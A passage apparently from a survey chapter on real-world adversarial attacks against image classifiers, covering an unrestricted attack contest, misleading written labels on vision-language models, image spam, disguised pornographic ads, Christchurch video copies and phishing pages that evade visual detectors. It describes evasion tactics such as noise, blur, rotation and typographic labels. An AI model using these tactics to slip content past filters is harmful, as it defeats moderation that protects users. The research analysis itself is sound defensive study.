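Two months after Gilmer and colleagues published their paper, another team at Google set out to replace the standard rules with a contest. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) gives the same reason, that real attackers often do not have to keep their changes small. In the contest, attackers could photograph birds, render them in three dimensions, edit several pictures together or produce new ones with a generative model.

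The defender's model had to answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain, and a single confident mistake would defeat it. It could abstain on every picture an attacker sent, but a model that abstained on everything would be useless, so Brown and colleagues required it to answer at least 80% of a private set of normal pictures and to get all of those answers right. Attackers would have full access to the model. The first model to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

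At least three people had to examine each picture an attacker sent. All of them had to be sure whether it showed a bird or a bicycle, and to agree that the subject was real, complete, unobstructed and large enough to fill half the picture. These rules kept disputes to a minimum but excluded some realistic attacks. A bicycle with a bag over its saddle would not have counted, and a bird with a line drawn across it probably would not have either.

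Brown and colleagues also calculated that, even with a generous limit of 16 brightness steps, the images that the standard rules allow attackers to make from ImageNet test photographs are less than one in $10^{4494}$ of all possible images. This fraction exaggerates how restrictive the rules are, because nearly all possible images are coloured static, which the contest did not allow either.

Before the contest itself came a warm-up with fixed attacks, whose results the organisers published on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The columns in the table below have these meanings:

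- Corruptions: common kinds of damage to a picture, such as noise and blur.
- Spatial: the rotation and shift that do the most harm, found by trying a grid of combinations on each of 1,000 pictures.
- SPSA: small pixel changes to 1,000 pictures, within a limit on the largest change to any pixel. The attack estimates the gradient from the model's confidence scores.
- Boundary: small pixel changes to 100 pictures, within a limit on straight-line distance. The attack uses only the model's decisions.

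Each figure is the model's percentage accuracy at 80% coverage, meaning the model may skip the 20% of pictures it is least confident about.

| Model | Unaltered | Corruptions | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on birds and bicycles | 98.8 | 74.6 | 49.5 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Ordinary, trained on ImageNet | 100 | 99.2 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 95.0 |
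| LLR_ADV_TRAIN, December 2019 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The ordinary model trained on ImageNet withstood most rotations and shifts but almost no small pixel changes, so the subtle attacks were much stronger in this test. The task was easier than those of Engstrom and colleagues because it had only two very different classes and allowed models to skip the hardest pictures. On a similar warm-up task with two kinds of digit, the results were closer to theirs. A digit model trained to resist attacks with the method of Mądry and colleagues got 19.6% right under the SPSA attack, while an undefended model got none right. Both scored 0% against rotation and shift.

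The teams behind the two later entries had developed new ways of hardening classifiers. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes the method behind TRADESv2, which its developers adapted for the contest to tolerate spatial changes as well. The entry with perfect scores came from Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato.

A perfect score in the warm-up is weak evidence of security, because every entrant knew the attacks in advance. Brown and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately worthless defence, written in a few lines of code, that adds random noise to each picture and rounds the model's scores to 0 or 1. The noise keeps moving the border that the Boundary Attack follows, and the rounding leaves SPSA with no gradient to estimate. Both attacks fail, though the model is no better at recognising birds. The defence does not work against the spatial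 attack, because that attack tries every combination.

The main phase, in which people would have invented new attacks, appears never to have opened. In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were checking the perfect entry and "preparing to launch" the full contest, according to a copy of their status note on Ecosyste.ms, which indexes open-source projects. The code that Brown and colleagues published has not changed since September 2020. Users' questions, also copied there, include "Has this contest been abandoned ?" and a later request for news that was still open when the service last copied the list. The contest therefore produced no record of what attackers free to invent their own methods would have done to the two best models.

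### Generated pictures and written labels

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) focused on attacks that create new images instead of altering existing ones. It used a generative model to make pictures of digits, house numbers and faces. The attacks fooled classifiers more than 84% of the time, and paid workers confirmed that the pictures did not confuse people. Some also fooled a model that the attackers had not seen and that had a mathematical guarantee against small changes. That guarantee does not cover newly created pictures.

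Newer image generators have made such attacks faster. In *TAIGen*, Roy, Jain and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise in steps, and added their changes during a few of those steps. Pictures prepared using one classifier, VGGNet, also fooled ResNet 70.6% of the time, MNASNet 80.8% and ShuffleNet 97.8%. MNASNet and ShuffleNet are small networks built for phones, so their higher rates may be partly because they are easier to fool.

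Hardened models do not stop these attacks either. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) reports results on four hardened models for SAE, an older attack that shifts a picture's colours. The models' average error rate was 6.7% on unaltered pictures and 28.6% on pictures altered by SAE, even though the attacker had prepared the altered pictures on a different model. The hardened models still labelled about seven in ten of the altered pictures correctly, so the paper overstates the case for SAE when it concludes that defences aimed at norm-bounded changes "remain ineffective" against unrestricted attacks. However, an attacker who can try several pictures is still likely to get at least one misclassified.

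*SCOOTER* (2025) tested six unrestricted attacks on a ResNet-50 model hardened against changes of up to 4/255, and shows a photograph on which all six succeeded. Researchers often assume that their altered pictures look natural, so the study also had 346 people rate altered and real pictures, collecting 17,300 ratings of each. Without such checks, an attack may count as successful even if people would misread the picture too.

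The easiest visible attack on recent models is to write the wrong answer on the object, which anyone with a pen can do. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, traces the idea to Goh and colleagues, who stuck handwritten labels on objects. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, then classified each object as whatever was written on its label. People can read the label too, but it does not fool them.

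For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs of objects with misleading words attached. The words reduced accuracy by 26% on average across 99 vision-language models, according to *Not What You Asked For*. Words added by computer had much the same effect as handwritten ones. Westerhoff and colleagues found that the attack still worked on the leading models of early 2025, but less well on those with a larger language model behind the image encoder. These models also understood the text better, which may help them recognise that the words are only a label.

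Even models that read text better can miss text that people see. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) reports that when a picture contains two legible layers of text, vision-language models read only one of them. This error is different from being misled by a false label, but an attacker could also exploit it with plainly visible text.

### Whether resisting small changes is necessary

Defenders of the standard rules reasonably reply that invisible changes also preserve an image's content, so a model that fails against them also fails against an attacker who can make any content-preserving change.

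Let $R(S)$ be the share of pictures that a model labels correctly after the most damaging change in a set $S$. If $S$ is part of a larger set $C$, the attacker has at least as many options in $C$, so

$$S \subseteq C \quad\Rightarrow\quad R(C) \le R(S).$$

If a model is only 40% accurate against small changes, it can be at most 40% accurate against all content-preserving changes. A model must therefore resist small changes to be secure against a strong attacker, meaning one who can make any change in $C$ and can find the most damaging one.

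Good results under the standard rules are not sufficient for a high $R(C)$, because the inequality gives only an upper limit on it. The digit model of Mądry and colleagues resisted small changes but scored 0% when the background could change. Better results under the standard rules raise the upper limit, but that makes no difference if the model fails for some other reason.

The inequality also does not apply to a weak attacker, who tries a few changes without looking for the worst one. The model's security then depends on how often it fails on the changes people try, and $R(S)$ does not determine whether that rate is high or low. The ordinary bird classifier trained on ImageNet got 1.6% right under the SPSA attack, yet someone who only blurred or dirtied the pictures would almost never have fooled it. The hardened digit model withstood small changes better than the ordinary one, but ten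 random rotations and shifts fooled it more often.

Tests other than small pixel changes are also necessary, because the same inequality holds for any other part of $C$, including random lines and ten random rotations. Gilmer and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should begin with simple attackers, since a model that cannot withstand random changes cannot withstand a skilled attacker who can make the same changes. Such tests are also harder to get wrong, because anyone can count errors on pictures with random lines, whereas a weak search for the worst small change can make a model look secure.

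Some researchers suggest that defenders who do not know what attackers will try should collect many families of content-preserving changes, train models on some and test them on the rest. They warn that a good score would still not prove that a model can resist an intelligent adversary, because random changes usually mislead models less than changes chosen to mislead them.

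## Images made to get past content filters

Spammers and sellers of banned goods have altered images to get past content filters for about twenty years, and researchers have collected thousands of these images. They show how people alter images when money is at stake, which laboratory tests cannot show.

### Spam hidden in pictures

By the mid-2000s, email filters had become good at recognising junk mail from its wording, so spammers put the words into a picture. *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection* (Wang, Josephson and colleagues, 2007) reports that image spam grew from 10% to 35% of all spam during 2006. Some defenders compared each picture file with known spam, so spammers made every copy slightly different. Other defenders used software that reads the text in a picture, and spammers responded with wavy or tilted lettering and cluttered backgrounds.

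Wang and colleagues collected 1,071 spam images from seven email accounts between December 2006 and February 2007, and sorted them into 178 batches of near-copies. In 954 images (89%), the spammer had moved the message to a different place in the image, often along with other changes. Random dots appeared in 344 images and background lines of varying colour in 329. Only two images differed from each other too slightly for anyone to notice, by a few bits in the file.

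A recipient sees one copy of a spam image and has no template to compare it with, so spammers can add dots and lines freely as long as the message stays easy to read. Wang and colleagues found that spammers limited these changes to keep the message readable, which helped defenders. Given one known image from a batch, a filter that combined votes from three simple similarity measures detected 88.9% of the others and wrongly flagged about 72 of 10 million ordinary photographs.

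The two almost identical pictures show that real attackers sometimes make invisible changes. But changing any bit of a file defeats an exact comparison, so the attackers didn't need a gradient to make these changes.

A spam filter could still catch an email whose picture got past its image check. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007), in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, tested a free filter that adds up points from many rules and rejects a message whose total is too high. An add-on read the text in attached pictures and added points for suspicious words. The researchers took 1,779 real spam emails and replaced their pictures with artificial ones, using three kinds of distortion common in real spam. People could still read the text at the highest setting, but the add-on detected none of the pictures with two of the distortions and about 66% with the third. The complete filter,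 in its best configuration, still caught between 75% and 90% of the emails because its other rules did not depend on the picture.

Results on the spammers' own pictures were similar. The add-on recognised about 25% of them, and it raised the share of emails that the whole filter caught from 80.8% to 86.8%.

Attackers still put an email's main message inside an image. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) found this in 47% of 386 phishing emails.

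### Pornographic advertisements on Chinese social media

The largest study of altered pictures from real sellers is *Stealthy Porn* by Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019). Between March and August 2018, they collected 3,813,888 pictures from Baidu Tieba, a large Chinese forum site, and 228,810 from comments on the microblogging site Sina Weibo. Both sites ban explicit content. The researchers reported finding 4,353 pornographic pictures that advertised something and could get past a filter, or about one in every 930 collected.

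Their tool, Malèna, relied on the contact details and at least some recognisable sexual content, neither of which a seller can remove without losing customers. It worked in four steps.

1. It looked for text or a QR code (a square barcode that a phone can read) and discarded pictures with neither.
2. A neural network outlined each person in the picture, and the tool cut out that region.
3. A second network, trained on 85,000 pornographic pictures and about 100,000 others, judged each region separately. Noise elsewhere in the picture therefore had less effect.
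4. The tool ran the remaining pictures through four existing detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and the company Clarifai, and kept those that at least one detector missed.

The researchers tested the tool on 500 pictures they had labelled by hand, half of which were the kind they wanted. It flagged 233 pictures, 212 of them correctly. This means that 91% of the pictures it flagged were correct (its precision) and that it found 85% of the targets (its recall). Most misses happened because the tool failed to detect the text. The false alarms included athletes, comic books and close-ups of hands and feet.

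The 91% is not a reliable estimate for the full search, where targets were far rarer than in the test. The tool wrongly reported 21 of the 250 other pictures in the test (8.4%). At that rate, it would have reported about 340,000 ordinary pictures from the two sites, but the final list has only 4,353 entries. Either the ordinary pictures in the test were unusually difficult, or somebody removed mistakes from the list. Yuan and colleagues call the listed pictures "confirmed" and inspected all of them for subtle changes, which would have exposed large numbers of errors. However, they do not describe a separate check of each one.

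They sorted the alterations into seven kinds:

| Alteration | Pictures | Share of finds |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 2,130 | 49% |
| Covering part of the picture | 1,517 | 35% |
| Rotation | 1,083 | 25% |
| Blur | 829 | 19% |
| Colour change | 160 | 4% |
| Overlaid texture | 132 | 3% |
| Transparency and overlay | 46 | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many pictures combine several alterations, and 816 have at least three. Even so, at least 88 pictures must have none of the seven. The table lists 5,897 alterations, and the 816 pictures account for at least 2,448 of them, which leaves at most 3,449 for the other 3,537 pictures. The tool never tests whether anyone altered a picture, so an unaltered pornographic advertisement also qualified if one of the four detectors missed it, much as in the test-set attack.

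Of the pictures the tool kept, Yahoo's detector recognised the most, but still only 39.7%, and Clarifai's recognised the fewest, at 28.5%. 35.6% got past all four detectors. These figures understate the detectors' accuracy, because the tool had already discarded every picture that all four recognised.

A controlled test gives better evidence that the alterations themselves caused errors. Yuan and colleagues took 250 ordinary pornographic pictures and applied noise, blur, transparency, rotation and colour changes, each at four settings. With all five alterations, Google's and Yahoo's detectors rated the pictures as less likely to be explicit, although some settings had little effect.

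### What the customer needs to see

Visible damage matters little to these sellers because an interested customer needs only to recognise what the picture offers and read the contact details, and will not report the picture for being speckled or crooked. The seller can also start from any explicit picture, so the input is content-constrained, much as in the 2018 scenario of people who post prohibited images.

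Sellers can alter a QR code so that a filter misses it but a customer can still scan it. Yuan and colleagues found 1,430 QR codes in the pictures, many with unusual shapes or faint markings. A common open-source scanner failed on 595 of them, but the scanner in WeChat, the messaging app customers already had on their phones, could read them. Sellers also replaced the names of messaging apps with slang, emojis or characters that sound the same in Chinese. The text looks strange, but customers who know the slang can understand it.

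Altering pictures also takes little effort because sellers can reuse them. In the largest campaign, which advertised at least seven sexual apps, 1,238 of the 1,325 pictures were versions of the same original. Sellers can also reuse each other's pictures, and some of those collected appeared to be advertisements with the original contact details erased. Across the whole collection, 251 accounts posted the most frequently repeated picture a total of 4,171 times.

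A seller who posts this often does not need each copy to last. The researchers' program continuously revisited the newest forum posts to catch pictures before moderators deleted them. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted the pictures it found, whereas 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active. The pictures had evaded the filters long enough to appear, but Yuan and colleagues do not establish which filters the two sites applied to uploads or how many altered pictures those filters blocked, so the study gives no success rate for the sellers.

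In a smaller search of 80,000 pictures from popular Twitter posts, the researchers found only six examples. They suggest that strict censorship in China gives sellers there more reason to disguise their pictures.

### The search for invisible changes

Yuan and colleagues also looked for sellers who had used methods from the research literature. They searched all the pictures they had found for ones with almost imperceptible changes that had got past all four detectors, and found none. They widened the search to pictures without advertising and again found none.

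Malèna finds visibly altered pictures, so it might miss invisible changes. To test this, the researchers used a strong gradient-based attack to make 200 subtly altered pictures that Yahoo's detector accepted as harmless. Malèna recognised 196 of them, so its design does not fully explain why its finds included no such pictures.

This evidence is still weaker than it looks. The researchers used Yahoo's model, which anyone can download, to compute all 200 pictures, and changes that fool one model often fail on another. A method aimed at Malèna's own networks might have evaded it, though no seller had a reason to try in 2018. The search also included only images that fooled all four detectors, while a seller on Tieba only had to get past Tieba's filter. An invisible change computed for that filter might have failed against Google's or Clarifai's detector, and the search would then have excluded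 the image.

The study is strong evidence that real attacks do not need to be invisible. Thousands of visibly damaged pictures appeared on two large sites that ban such content, and many of them also fooled commercial detectors.

It gives more limited support to the claim that real attackers do not use gradients. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the sellers "likely" relied on a fixed set of tricks instead of gradient descent. This fits the evidence, since noise, blur and rotation are standard functions of image editors and the same few tricks recur across thousands of pictures. But as Apruzzese and colleagues concede, the finished pictures alone can hardly establish whether the sellers used gradients.

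Anyone can apply these alterations without knowing machine learning, which indirectly supports the claim that attackers don't need that knowledge. However, the researchers did not speak to any sellers, so they could not tell what the sellers knew. Whoever designed QR codes that only some scanners can read had some kind of technical skill.

These findings don't show what share of all evasion is crude, because the study covers only one type of advertisement, on the busiest parts of two sites, during a few months of 2018. The tool also misses pictures in which a seller has disguised the contact details or sexual content too well, so even crude methods are probably more common than it counted.

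### Copies of the Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a man attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the shootings live on Facebook. The company removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the next 24 hours. It blocked more than 1.2 million of these during upload and took down about 300,000 after they were posted, according to *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019) by its vice president Guy Rosen. Attempted uploads to YouTube peaked at one per second, The Atlantic reported in *Why The New Zealand Shooting Video Keeps Circulating* (2019).

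Facebook looked for copies by matching, which is a different task from classification. The company computes a short code from a known video and compares it with the codes of new uploads. Small changes to a picture change its code only slightly. Yuan and colleagues used a 128-bit code to compare the frames of animated pictures, and explain that identical frames differ in no bits, while unrelated frames differ in about half. A matching system therefore needs a limit between the two on how many bits may differ. A higher limit catches more altered copies but also blocks more unrelated videos.

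Rosen says copies got through because there were so many versions of the video. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions, and its chief operating officer later put the number at 900, according to Pacific Media Watch. A core group kept uploading versions edited to defeat the company's detection. Many other people changed the video by accident, for instance by pointing a phone at a television or recording their computer screen, sometimes with the browser toolbar showing. Sonderby (2019) confirms in *Update on New Zealand* that screen recordings were harder to detect, and says that Facebook began to match the soundtrack as well.

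The method behind these accidental changes is clearer than the method behind the Chinese advertisements. A person who films a television with a phone does not compute a gradient or need to know anything about machine learning. But most of these people were not attackers, and Rosen does not describe how the core group edited its versions. The case shows that ordinary, visible changes could defeat a large company's matching system, but it is weaker evidence of which methods deliberate evaders prefer.

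The figures also include only what Facebook found. Seven weeks later, a researcher who tracks terrorist material online found nine versions still on Facebook and Instagram, as Newshub reported in *More copies of Christchurch mosque attack video found on Facebook, Instagram* (2019). These were excerpts showing parts of the attack, and they had been online since the week it happened.

Facebook's classifiers for violent content missed the original, unaltered broadcast. Rosen says that the company had too few examples of such events to train a system to recognise them, and that a more sensitive system might have flagged thousands of harmless video-game streams.

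### Current filters and simple alterations

*Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simple alterations can fool newer filters, which use much larger models. It covered three commercial services that websites use to screen pictures: OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. The seven alterations included blur, noise and colour changes, and none used gradients or any knowledge of the services' models.

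They counted how often an alteration $T$ turned a rejection into an acceptance:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(T)=\frac{\#\{x : f(x)=\text{unsafe and } f(T(x))=\text{safe}\}}{\#\{x : f(x)=\text{unsafe}\}}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the service's decision on picture $x$, and $\#$ counts pictures. The measure leaves out pictures the service accepted in their original form, so the table shows those separately. All the numbers come from the same 1,000 pornographic pictures.

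| | OpenAI | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted without alteration | 8.8% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| Rejected pictures accepted after the most effective fixed colour change | 8.1% | 44.0% | 6.3% |
| Rejected pictures accepted after noise, within a similarity limit | 30.4% | 45.5% | 31.7% |

The similarity limit in the last row is a score of at least 0.6, where 1 means identical, which leaves room for plainly visible damage. Alecci and colleagues relied on this score and did not ask people whether they could still recognise the pictures. A porn seller's customers would probably tolerate more damage than this, so the limit may understate what a seller could do.

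Based on the top row, a test-set attack would need an average of about 11 tries against OpenAI's service, 26 against Amazon's and 67 against Google's, if the tries are independent. Some of the pictures may not have been very explicit, because the researchers relied on the label of the whole collection and did not check each picture.

OpenAI's service was less stable on other material. On a collection of sexual, violent and self-harm pictures, the most effective colour change reversed 34.7% of its rejections, and self-harm pictures were the most likely to get through. On a collection of hateful memes, the figure was 21.5%. The meme result is harder to interpret because, according to OpenAI's documentation, the service checks for hate only in text inputs, not in images. It rejected only 1,337 of 11,605 unaltered memes, presumably for sexual, violent or self-harm content.

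This experiment used standard research collections, so it shows what sellers could do today but not whether they are doing it. It also tested each service alone. A real platform can also consider an account's age, its posting habits and reports from users, and in the 2007 spam experiment such signals could catch most of what the image check missed. Alecci and colleagues therefore advise websites to use these services alongside other checks.

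Sellers can now generate new pictures instead of altering old ones. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 real and AI-generated pictures in eleven categories of unsafe content. Some classifiers trained only on real photographs did worse on generated pictures, which often had an artistic style or combined several scenes in a grid. Small adversarial changes also misled most of the classifiers more easily on AI-generated pictures.

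Accuracy varied widely by subject even without an attack. Qu and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$ and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. The average score was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking pictures but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, still missed some neo-Nazi symbols in tattoos. GPT-4V dates from 2023, so newer models may do better.

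### Advertisements that needed no disguise

Some sellers have avoided the filter without altering anything. AI Forensics' *Pay-to-Play* (2025) found more than 3,000 pornographic advertisements that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had approved and distributed over the previous year. Meta's systems removed identical material when user accounts uploaded it as ordinary posts, so the company evidently had a detector that worked on these pictures but did not stop the advertisements.

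As with knocking over the stop sign, the seller succeeds without causing a labelling error. The existing model already gave the right answer, so a model that resisted every alteration in this section would have made no difference.

A later count suggests that Meta's advertising checks remained weak, although it concerns a different product and does not cover altered pictures. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* found that Meta had run at least 11,336 advertisements since February 2026 for websites that promise to undress people in photographs. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them, but by then the advertisements had reached millions of users.

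## Phishing pages that evade visual detectors

In phishing, a criminal copies the login page of a bank, shop or email service, lures people to the copy and collects the passwords they type. People who want pornography put up with a speckled or crooked advertisement, but phishing victims have no reason to tolerate a page that looks odd, and they can close it. A phisher therefore has to deceive people as well as software. Phishing pages show whether attackers still make visible changes when the people looking at the picture are their victims.

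### How a visual detector works

A phisher can copy the appearance of a bank's login page but not its web address, which belongs to the bank. Visual detectors look for this mismatch. Yuan, Rado and colleagues (2026), in *I can't recognize (yet)*, describe how a detector that relies on logos checks a suspicious page:

1. The detector opens the page and takes a screenshot.
2. A neural network finds the logo in the screenshot.
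3. Another network converts the logo into a row of numbers, which the detector compares with the rows for the logos of known brands.
4. If the logo matches a brand's, the detector checks whether the page's address belongs to that brand. If it does not, the detector reports phishing.

PhishIntention, a published detector that researchers often test, has a list of 277 brands. It measures the similarity of two rows of numbers $e$ and $r$ by the cosine of the angle between them,

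$$\cos(e,r)=\frac{e\cdot r}{\|e\|\,\|r\|},$$

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Two logos match if the cosine is above 0.87. If nothing on the list matches, PhishIntention treats the page as harmless. Otherwise it would raise a false alarm whenever it met a brand outside its list or a brand with a new logo.

Detectors that compare logos report phishing only if a page's logo is similar enough to one on their list. This helps phishers, because any change that keeps every cosine similarity below the threshold is enough to evade detection. They don't need the detector to mistake their page for a particular other brand's. Detectors that compare whole screenshots likewise report phishing only if the page looks enough like a genuine page on their list.

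The victim, however, has to believe that the page is real. Victims rarely have the genuine page open beside the copy, so the copy only has to be a non-suspicious input that contains a password form. *VisualPhishNet* (2019), which describes a detector for whole screenshots, makes the stricter assumption that phishers have a reason to avoid "very perceptible noise", such as large changes to logos and colours, because it might make a page look less trustworthy. Real phishing pages and user surveys can test this assumption.

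### Uncertain pages from July 2022

Apruzzese and colleagues asked a well-known security company for data from the phishing detector it was using. In July 2022 alone, the detector scored about 9,000 phishing pages too close to the boundary to classify automatically, so experts had to review them. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Their makers may not have altered anything to evade the detector, since a model can easily err on an unfamiliar kind of page.

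The researchers then examined 100 of the remaining pages, and two of them tried to infer how each page had evaded the detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, reprint the counts:

| Inferred tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
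| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "Log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several tactics. A person can see all these changes, and anyone who can edit a picture or a web page can make them. Apruzzese and colleagues say such techniques have been known for decades.

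The table describes how the pages looked, which may not reflect what their makers intended. Enlarging a small copy of a logo blurs it, so a phisher can produce a blurry logo without thinking about detectors. Yuan, Hao and colleagues point out that only the attackers could confirm the tactics. The detector is also secret, so outsiders cannot check which feature of a page lowered its score.

The way the company collected the pages is a further limitation. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe a commercial detector that is probably the same one, since three of them also worked on the 2022 sample. It calculates a confidence $C$ that a page imitates a brand and compares it with two limits:

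$$\begin{aligned} C \ge t_{\text{high}} &: \text{phishing},\\ t_{\text{low}} < C < t_{\text{high}} &: \text{queue for a human expert},\\ C \le t_{\text{low}} &: \text{harmless}. \end{aligned}$$

The 2022 pages came from the middle band. An attack that works very well pushes $C$ below $t_{\text{low}}$, and the page never reaches the queue. A competent attacker using gradients would aim for this, so the sample would miss the attacks that would disprove the paper's title. It would also miss the most successful simple attacks. The proportions in the table therefore cannot represent all evasive pages.

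Apruzzese and colleagues also searched a public database of AI incidents and found no attack that used gradients. In their 2023 talk, they still concluded "We cannot prove it (yet)" about the title's claim that real attackers don't compute gradients.

The sample is better evidence that real attacks can be visible. Draganovic and colleagues say that the pages in the middle band were not blocked straight away and appeared on users' screens. Blurring a logo did not stop a page from getting through, whether the phisher did it on purpose or by accident. The company also runs other defences, so a phisher had to do more than get past this detector.

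### The 2021 evasion contest

The same paper also examines a 2021 contest in which people tried to get phishing pages past a detector. Entrants could submit pages and see the results but had no access to the model, and the winner was whoever needed the fewest queries. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the first-place team used 320 queries and the third-place team used 608. Both teams relied only on their expertise in phishing and web pages.

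The third-place team submitted a solution first, and the winners submitted last. Apruzzese and colleagues infer from this that counting queries leaves out much of the effort an attack takes, because the winners may have needed fewer queries by spending more time thinking. A criminal whose pages stay online for only a day or so might prefer the faster method.

The contest shows that skilled people can beat a machine-learning detector without gradients or a search algorithm, but not that unskilled people can. It is only indirect evidence about image classifiers, because phishing detectors can examine a page's code or address instead of its appearance, and the contest's detector may have done so. The entrants were also competing for a prize rather than stolen passwords, so they may have chosen different methods than criminals would.

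### How much visible change people accept

A phishing page that evades a detector must still fool some of the people who see it. Draganovic and colleagues therefore showed evasive pages to 126 people, mostly from Austria, Germany and Switzerland, without telling them that the survey was about phishing. The researchers had received hundreds of screenshots from the company, and expected most to make people suspicious because they were so poorly made. They picked 18, including some careful copies, and added two genuine pages.

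Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each screenshot showed a popular brand's page. The phishing pages averaged about 4, and the first five about 4.5. Even a supposed Netflix page that looked nothing like the real one averaged 2.8 among men and 3.3 among women.

These ratings probably overstate the danger. Agreeing that a picture shows a brand's page is easier than trusting the page with a password, and the screenshots did not include web addresses. Draganovic and colleagues also put most of the best copies first, to avoid making people suspicious early. Ratings fell towards the end, but this order makes it hard to tell whether the later pages were less convincing or participants had become warier.

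One of the 18 pages was a copy of Instagram's login page that the researchers describe as a perfect likeness. It might have contained a change too small to see, or the detector might have given a good copy a middling score. No one can tell which from a screenshot, so the company's sample may include an unrecognised invisible attack.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues ran a larger study with a comparison group. They told 470 people in the United States to look out for phishing and showed each person 15 screenshots, seven of which were genuine. For half the participants, the other eight were ordinary phishing pages. The remaining participants saw four evasive pages made in the laboratory and four of the 100 real evasive pages from 2022. The researchers made the laboratory pages by adding typing errors, a row of images at the bottom, a readable password field or a new background.

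An attacker cares about two probabilities. Let $v$ be the chance that a page gets past the detector and $d$ the chance that it deceives a person who sees it. The page then deceives a share $vd$ of the people who are sent to it. A change that turns these values into $v'$ and $d'$ is worth making if

$$v'd' > vd, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{v'}{v} > \frac{d}{d'}.$$

The last column of the table applies this rule to the study's results. It shows how many times as often an altered page must get past the detector, compared with an ordinary page, to deceive as many people.

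| Phishing page | Recognised by participants | Deceived participants | Break-even ratio $d/d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% | 49% | 1 |
| Added typing errors | 85% | 15% | 3.3 |
| Images, password field or background | 50–56% | 44–50% | 1.0–1.1 |
| Real evasive pages from 2022 | 63% | 37% | 1.3 |

If ordinary phishing pages got past a detector 20% of the time, pages like the real evasive ones would have to get past it more than about 26% of the time to be worth making, which is a small increase for a tactic that works. This calculation assumes that evasion made the pages less convincing, but they may have been less convincing simply because careless phishers made them.

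The results partly support the assumption in *VisualPhishNet*, since people recognised the real evasive pages more often than ordinary phishing pages. But they noticed some large changes far less than some small ones. Replacing the whole background made no measurable difference, and Yuan, Hao and colleagues found that only 4% of the explanations they analysed for these pages mentioned it, compared with 74% that mentioned the errors on pages with typing errors. A misspelt word changes very few pixels, so it would count as much subtler than a new background under a norm bound based on the number of changed pixels.

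Familiarity with the original page is evidently no substitute for having it at hand for comparison. Participants in the first study were slightly easier to deceive if they were familiar with the brand, and those in the second made slightly more mistakes about brands whose sites they often visited. Yuan, Hao and colleagues suspect overconfidence.

The second study probably underestimates how many people such pages deceive, because participants knew they were looking for phishing. The laboratory pages evaded a detector that analyzes a page's code rather than its picture, so they show which changes people tolerate but not which ones mislead a visual detector.

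### Seven detectors on 451,000 real pages

A later study avoids the selection problem of the 2022 sample by starting from phishing reports instead of one detector's scores. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected phishing pages that security companies, banks and internet providers had reported between July 2021 and July 2023. They grouped the pages by appearance and kept up to 1,000 from each group, which left 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands. They then retrained and tested seven visual detectors, giving each the same brand information.

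Most of the detectors did markedly worse than in their developers' own tests on selected pages, and Ji and colleagues put the drop at 20.7%. PhishZoo, an older detector, caught 78.25% of the phishing pages, but it also raised a false alarm on 93.2% of genuine pages and named the right brand only 12.78% of the time.

Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 failures by hand and described three ways phishers evade the detectors. Some pages exploit the order of the detector's steps, for instance by leaving out the login form that one step looks for. Others have logos or layouts that the model places close to those of harmless pages. The rest use simple changes, such as a logo in another colour or no logo at all. One real phishing page replaced Facebook's lower-case name with capitals in a different typeface. The change is easy to see, but a person who is not thinking about the logo may not find it suspicious.

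These failures include pages that a detector passed with full confidence, which the 2022 sample could not contain. Simple, visible changes are common among these failures too, so the earlier result is less likely to have come only from sampling the middle band.

Some of the failures came from outdated logo lists rather than evasion. When a brand changes its logo, a detector that has only the old one will miss a faithful copy of the new one. The phishers also had little reason to target these seven detectors, which are research systems, so they may have made the changes that misled the detectors for another purpose. Some pages resemble harmless ones in the model's internal representation. An attacker could produce that effect using gradients, but a badly drawn logo could also produce it by chance.

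The collection has its own gaps. It includes only pages that someone reported, and the researchers left out any design with 20 or fewer screenshots. If a phisher made just a few pages for one company, they would probably not appear.

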